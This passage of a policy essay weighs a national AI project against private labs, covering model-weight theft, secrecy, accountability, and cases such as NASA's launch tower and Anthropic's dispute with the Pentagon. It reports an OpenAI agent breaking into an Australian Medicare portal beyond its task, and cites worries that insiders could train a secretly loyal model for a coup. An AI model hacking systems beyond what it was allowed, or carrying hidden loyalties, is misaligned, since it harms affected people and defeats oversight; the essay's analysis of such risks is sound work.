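A merged project would therefore be an improvement even if it were three or four times as likely to be robbed as any one lab is now. But the labs use many of the same suppliers and cloud companies, so one flaw might expose all of them. If they always failed together, the chance of a theft would be only 10%, and the merged project would have to get its own risk below that. A theft from the merged project would also be worse, because the thief would get all the labs' best ideas.

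A merged project's size can also make it less secure. Forethought distinguishes between weak points that increase with the number of projects, such as security systems, and those that increase with the number of people and buildings. Merging five labs reduces the first kind but not the second. If the project then hired thousands more people and built new data centers, it could have more weak points than the separate labs had.

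Forethought thinks it is unclear whether a merger would make theft more or less likely overall. It thinks a merger would probably protect model weights better against weaker thieves than against China, which has both the skill to get through strong defenses and the most reason to try. That seems right, and it is a problem for people who want a national project mainly to beat China.

The government could instead provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them. In the example, if new rules halved each lab's risk to 5%, the chance of at least one theft would fall from 41% to about 23%, without a merger. The labs would have a strong incentive to comply if the government barred those that didn't from training frontier models. Security research would also cost each lab less if they could share the results.

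This would not be entirely new, since more than 10,000 American company sites already hold clearances for classified work and government inspectors check them. But those inspectors have no experience with frontier AI, and Gong's case shows that company staff can steal defense technology too. Belfield proposes a middle option, in which companies and allied governments would carry out the largest training runs together at a few heavily secured sites.

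### What secrecy costs

Strong security would slow the work down whoever owned the project. At the highest security levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on travel, remote work and communication. Some of these measures could take years to prepare. Researchers who can now try an idea the same afternoon might need permission to see another team's results.

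Hiring would also be slower. A top secret clearance has typically taken about eight months in recent years, although agencies can sometimes grant interim access sooner. Eight months is nearly half the 1.4-year delay that would cancel the gain from merging the five leading American labs. The government would have to process existing staff in stages, or let them keep working while it investigated them.

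The citizenship requirement for clearances could be a bigger obstacle than the wait. Among leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, about 38% had earned their first degrees in China and 37% in the United States, according to the think tank MacroPolo. Some have since become citizens, but a strict rule would still exclude a large share of the best researchers, and some of those excluded would presumably join foreign competitors.

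The Manhattan Project faced the same choice and let foreigners in. A citizenship rule would have kept out Fuchs, but also Enrico Fermi, who led the construction of the first reactor in 1942 and didn't become a citizen until 1944. It wouldn't have stopped Hall or Greenglass, who were both born in New York.

Compartmentalization can itself be dangerous. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that workers at Oak Ridge didn't know what they were making and were storing uranium in ways that might have started a nuclear chain reaction. The Army had kept the relevant physics from them for security reasons. Los Alamos sent Feynman to explain it, and the plant changed its procedures. In an AI project, a team that noticed a model behaving strangely might not be allowed to know that another team had seen the same behavior.

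Secrecy would also mean that fewer outsiders could check the project's models. Independent researchers, customers and rival labs currently find many of the faults in released models, and groups such as METR and the AI Security Institute test some models before release. A secret project could give some of these testers clearances, but there would be far fewer testers, and they couldn't publish their findings for others to check. The project's own scientists would have trouble publishing too, which would make the jobs less attractive and leave more mistakes uncorrected.

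A project could limit these drawbacks by applying its strictest rules to only a few things. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends this for private labs, starting with internal models that are more dangerous than anything they have released, including versions without safeguards. Some of RAND's experts wanted no more than a few dozen people to have access to the weights, while others thought such a drastic cut was unnecessary or unworkable. If the software let other researchers run experiments without copying the model, most of them could work under looser rules. But they would still know many of the training methods and could take that knowledge when they left.

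## Who could hold it to account?

To hold an organization to account, outsiders must be able to see what it is doing, question the people in charge, punish misconduct and stop the work. Secrecy weakens all four powers, and a national AI project would probably be very secret. Private labs keep secrets too, but different people hold these powers over them.

| Power | Over a government project | Over a private lab |
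|---|---|---|
| See | inspectors general, GAO, records requests | disclosure laws, outside testers, whistleblowers |
| Question | congressional committees | regulators, courts, congressional committees |
| Punish | the president, voters | courts, regulators, investors, customers |
| Stop | Congress, the president | courts, lenders, the lab's own board |

### What outsiders can see

An ordinary government project is easier to look into than a company. Congress approves its budget every year and publishes most of the details. The agency's inspector general can demand its documents, and GAO can audit it for Congress. Anyone can ask for an agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act of 1966. The agency is supposed to answer within 20 working days but often takes far longer.

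Classification removes much of this oversight. Agencies can refuse to release classified records, and Congress can approve secret spending in documents that few members read. The defense secretary can block an inspector general's audit to protect intelligence or military plans, though Congress must then be told. If the project hired private labs, the records law wouldn't usually cover files the labs kept for themselves, unless the contract made them government property.

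Inspectors general can also lose their jobs. In January 2025 President Trump fired about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. In September a judge ruled that he had broken the law, but didn't reinstate them.

Private labs don't have to answer public records requests. The main US disclosure law for frontier AI is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety plan and report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York passed a similar law with a 72-hour deadline, which takes effect in 2027.

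These laws rely on the labs to report on themselves, so whistleblowers matter a great deal. California protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger. Staff on a classified project could take their concerns to an inspector general or the intelligence committees in Congress, but they could go to prison for telling a journalist. The three researchers OpenAI fired in October could at least dispute the company's account in public.

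### Did the launch tower audits change anything?

NASA's launch tower is a good test of what auditors can achieve because they examined it repeatedly and published their findings. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General, the tower had no official baseline until June 2024, which made it harder for Congress to hold the agency accountable.

NASA's inspector general published a critical audit of Bechtel's contract in June 2022. Two months later, NASA added more than $400 million to the contract. Another critical audit followed in August 2024. In the two audits, the inspector general questioned nearly $6 million in award fees that NASA had paid Bechtel despite its poor performance. That was about a quarter of the award fees in the original contract, so losing it would have hurt Bechtel, but it was less than half a percent of the contract's eventual value.

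NASA stopped the work in February 2026, more than three and a half years after the first audit, but gave a reason other than the audit findings. Under a new presidential space policy, it no longer planned to fly the larger version of the rocket that needed the tower.

The audits may still have helped. NASA eventually set a baseline, and Bechtel's work improved somewhat after construction began. In its reply to the 2026 memo, NASA also cited the record of overruns to support its new plan. It is hard to know how much of this would have happened without the audits.

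The auditors reported to Congress, which had wanted the hardware. In a 2010 law, Congress told NASA to build the rocket and to use existing Space Shuttle contracts where practicable. It ordered the upper stage in 2015, and in 2018 it provided $350 million for a second launch tower that NASA hadn't requested in its budget. In May 2025 the White House proposed canceling the lunar space station and retiring the rocket after its third flight. Two months later, Congress approved $2.6 billion for the station and $4.1 billion for two more rockets.

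Jobs explain much of this support, but some members also doubted that commercial rockets would be ready in time and feared that China would reach the Moon first. Audits of a national AI project would have to be much faster than these were, because a leading lab can train several generations of models in three and a half years.

### Who has to answer questions?

Congressional committees can summon officials and company executives, but officials can resist for a long time if the president supports them. The House of Representatives subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House lawyer, in April 2019, and he didn't testify until June 2021. A committee run by the president's party may not summon anyone.

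Private labs also have to answer to regulators. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic by September 30, 2026, Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. On October 14 it sent both companies civil subpoenas, according to Curi's *Scoop* (2026). Each subpoena was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Later that month, Axios reported that the agency was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives.

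The FTC couldn't have sent these demands to the Department of Energy, because its powers don't extend to federal agencies. But consumer protection law is an awkward way to regulate frontier AI. Its ban on unfair or deceptive practices might cover a lab that exaggerated its safeguards, but it is much less suited to deciding whether a training run is too dangerous to begin.

### Who can punish it?

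People harmed by a company can sue it, obtain its internal documents and ask a jury for damages. In August 2025, for example, the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged part in his suicide. Courts are still working out how the law on negligence and defective products applies to AI.

Suing the federal government is harder, because it is immune unless it has agreed to be sued. A 1946 law allows many claims over careless employees but excludes decisions that involve policy judgment. Nearly 1,200 people used that law to sue over fallout from nuclear tests in Nevada. In 1984 a judge found that the government had negligently failed to warn them, but an appeals court threw out the case three years later because the conduct of the tests was a matter of policy. Congress set up a compensation fund in 1990. A government decision to train or release a dangerous model would probably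 count as policy too.

The government can also withhold evidence whose disclosure it says would endanger national security. After a military plane crashed in 1948, the widows of three civilian engineers sued, and the Air Force refused to hand over its accident report. The Supreme Court sided with the Air Force in 1953. The report, made public decades later, described poor maintenance and contained no important secrets.

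Contractors can share some of the government's protection from lawsuits. In 1988 the Supreme Court limited lawsuits against companies that build military equipment to precise government specifications. A lab that trains models for the state might therefore be harder to sue than one that sells them to the public.

Punishing a private lab has its own limits. The largest fine under California's law is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spent on computing every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A lab also can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. The government could pay far more, but victims might have to persuade Congress to pay.

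Investors can punish a lab by refusing to fund it, but they mostly care about profit. When OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, investors pressed for his return, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so other shareholders can't remove him.

Voters can remove a president but not a project director, and they have many other things to vote on. They also can't judge a project they don't know exists. The president can fire the director much faster than voters can act, but would probably be reluctant to admit that a favorite project had gone wrong.

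### Who can stop it?

Congress can end a government project by refusing to pay for it, and an agency can order its contractors to stop, as NASA did with the tower. These are strong formal powers, but the people who hold them are often the ones who started the project.

No general licensing law requires a private lab to get federal permission before it trains a model, but the White House influenced when labs released models in 2026, and courts can forbid illegal conduct. Some labs have also agreed to internal limits. In October 2025, for instance, Delaware's attorney general accepted OpenAI's new corporate structure on conditions that included giving a safety committee the power to halt a release, though that committee belongs to OpenAI's own nonprofit.

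### The Medicare breach

OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website shows how these powers work when a lab has something embarrassing to disclose. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get private data from one Australian health agency. Early on June 19, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

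OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. They didn't tell Australia until September 10, when they emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Officials noticed the message a day and a half later, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

The prime minister's office learned of the breach about 92 days after it happened. OpenAI may not have known for the first 54 days, which is worrying for a different reason. The next 29 days are harder to excuse, and the last nine were the Australian government's fault. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told Altman he was disappointed by the late disclosure. It also reported that the agent might have compromised three other government systems.

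California's law probably wouldn't have helped. Its definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, and this breach caused none of them. If the law had covered the breach, OpenAI would have missed the 15-day deadline, counted from August 12, by two weeks.

An Australian senator asked for the emails and a minister released them, so anyone can now follow what officials did almost hour by hour. No one outside OpenAI can trace the company's 29 days in the same way. Australia is considering an AI safety law for 2027 that could make such notice compulsory.

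An American government project might have behaved worse. If one of its AI agents broke into the computers of an ally such as Australia, officials could classify the incident, and Australians would have little hope of suing. The Atomic Energy Commission deliberately released radioactive iodine in 1949, and the release stayed secret for 36 years.

### One center of power or several?

Forethought thinks a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. It calls this a very uncertain best guess.

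The argument begins with the loss of rival labs, which have the expertise to spot misconduct in a competitor and a reason to expose it. Competition also pushes labs to sell their best models, so businesses, journalists and other governments have tools nearly as good as the labs' own. A single project could keep its best models for itself.

A single state-run project would be close to the president, and easier to absorb into the executive branch than several labs that each have their own relations with the government. Forethought worries that a few insiders could train a model to be secretly loyal to them, and that nobody outside the project would have the skill to notice. In the worst case, this could help someone carry out a coup.

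A government could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, or forbid the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But Forethought points out that these safeguards would be matters of policy, and a powerful project could abandon them. A lab that faces competition, by contrast, can't end it just by changing its own policy.

This is a good argument against a single project, regardless of how the government pays its contractors. It is weaker if one private lab would pull far ahead anyway, and it doesn't apply to a state that buys results from several labs and leaves them free to sell to others.

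Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) suggests sharing control among countries. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle routine matters alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founding countries. The founders would each hold part of the encrypted model weights, and each country's leaders could shut down the data centers. But half of the data centers would be in the United States, so its partners would have to trust that American officials hadn't disabled the shutdown switches.

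The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed that private companies develop AGI, with governments and the public able to buy shares in them. Any important decision would then need the approval of both the company and its host government, whereas a Manhattan Project for AI would need only the government's.

Suppose a company and a government would each approve a certain dangerous plan 30% of the time. If the plan needs both approvals and they decide independently, it goes ahead only 9% of the time. If the company depends on government contracts and always gives in to the government, the plan still goes ahead 30% of the time. Requiring both approvals can also block good plans.

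Nobody elected the company's chief executive, and citizens may not want that one person to overrule a government they chose, especially in a war. Bostrom thinks the choice may depend on how far one trusts the particular people likely to be in charge. That trust matters, but those people can change after the next election or board meeting, so it seems safer to choose an arrangement that can survive bad leaders.

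### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic tried to use a veto of this kind in 2026. Many of the facts are undisputed and appear in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The Pentagon had used a special version of Claude since March 2025 under terms that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two bans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that lawmakers hadn't anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote surveillance law.

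Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. If Anthropic did not agree by February 27, he would label it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to serve. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it.

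Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military.

Anthropic sued in two courts, which have reached very different conclusions. On August 27, the district court in California found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than similar models, and it was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos. The court said the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not impose such broad penalties.

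On September 25, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold a separate order under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority thought the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk in its systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It also found that Hegseth had stayed within the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

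On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. He notes that since 2018 the full court has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases.

Anthropic's veto was weak. Its limits existed only in the contract, and the company had no way to enforce them or see how the Pentagon was using Claude. The Pentagon could also turn to other labs, so Anthropic could refuse to take part but couldn't prevent the uses it objected to. If every lab had refused, the veto would have been much stronger, and so would the objection that nobody elected the labs' executives.

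Still, the dispute became public, and a court examined the government's reasons. If the director of a government laboratory raised the same objection and then resigned or was fired, the public might never hear about it. Members of Congress, not Amodei or Hegseth, are the best people to decide whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance, and they could write the answer into law.

### When the state owns what it regulates

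A government that owned part of a lab would profit from the company it was supposed to police. Suppose delaying a dangerous model would cut 10% from OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. A government with a 5% stake would lose about $4 billion on paper. With half the shares, as in the Sanders plan, it would lose about $43 billion, and voters' dividends might shrink.

The government has had this kind of conflict before. Until 2010, the Minerals Management Service both collected billions of dollars from offshore oil drilling and enforced the safety rules. That April, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people and caused an enormous oil spill. The government then divided the agency's work among three new bodies, so that rig inspectors no longer collected the money. Congress had earlier broken up the Atomic Energy Commission for a similar reason.

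Separating the regulator from the operator can work even when the state owns the operator. The Tennessee Valley Authority's reactors, for example, need licenses from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 1985 the authority shut down all five of its working reactors because of safety problems. It needed the commission's approval to restart them, and none ran again until 1988.

An AI regulator could have similar authority over government and private projects. Belfield describes how the rules for companies might develop. At first, a lab would have to notify the government of a large training run. Later it would also have to submit a case that the run was safe, and eventually it would need approval before starting. Inspectors could check data centers, and a lab that refused to cooperate would lose access to advanced chips. A regulator would find it hard to impose that penalty on a president's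 own project.

Secret work needs inspectors with security clearances. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, created in 1988, already provides them for nuclear weapons sites. It has its own experts and publishes many of its findings. The energy secretary must publicly accept or reject its recommendations, but the board can't order a site to close. An AI safety board would need the power to order a shutdown, because a dangerous training run could be over before anyone replied to a recommendation.

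Congress would have difficulty making such a board both powerful and independent. In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, although the law allowed removal only for specific causes, and the Supreme Court has been narrowing such protections. Congress could instead put the board in the legislative branch, alongside GAO, where the president couldn't fire its members. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that officials Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so that board could report on a dangerous training run but probably couldn't stop it.
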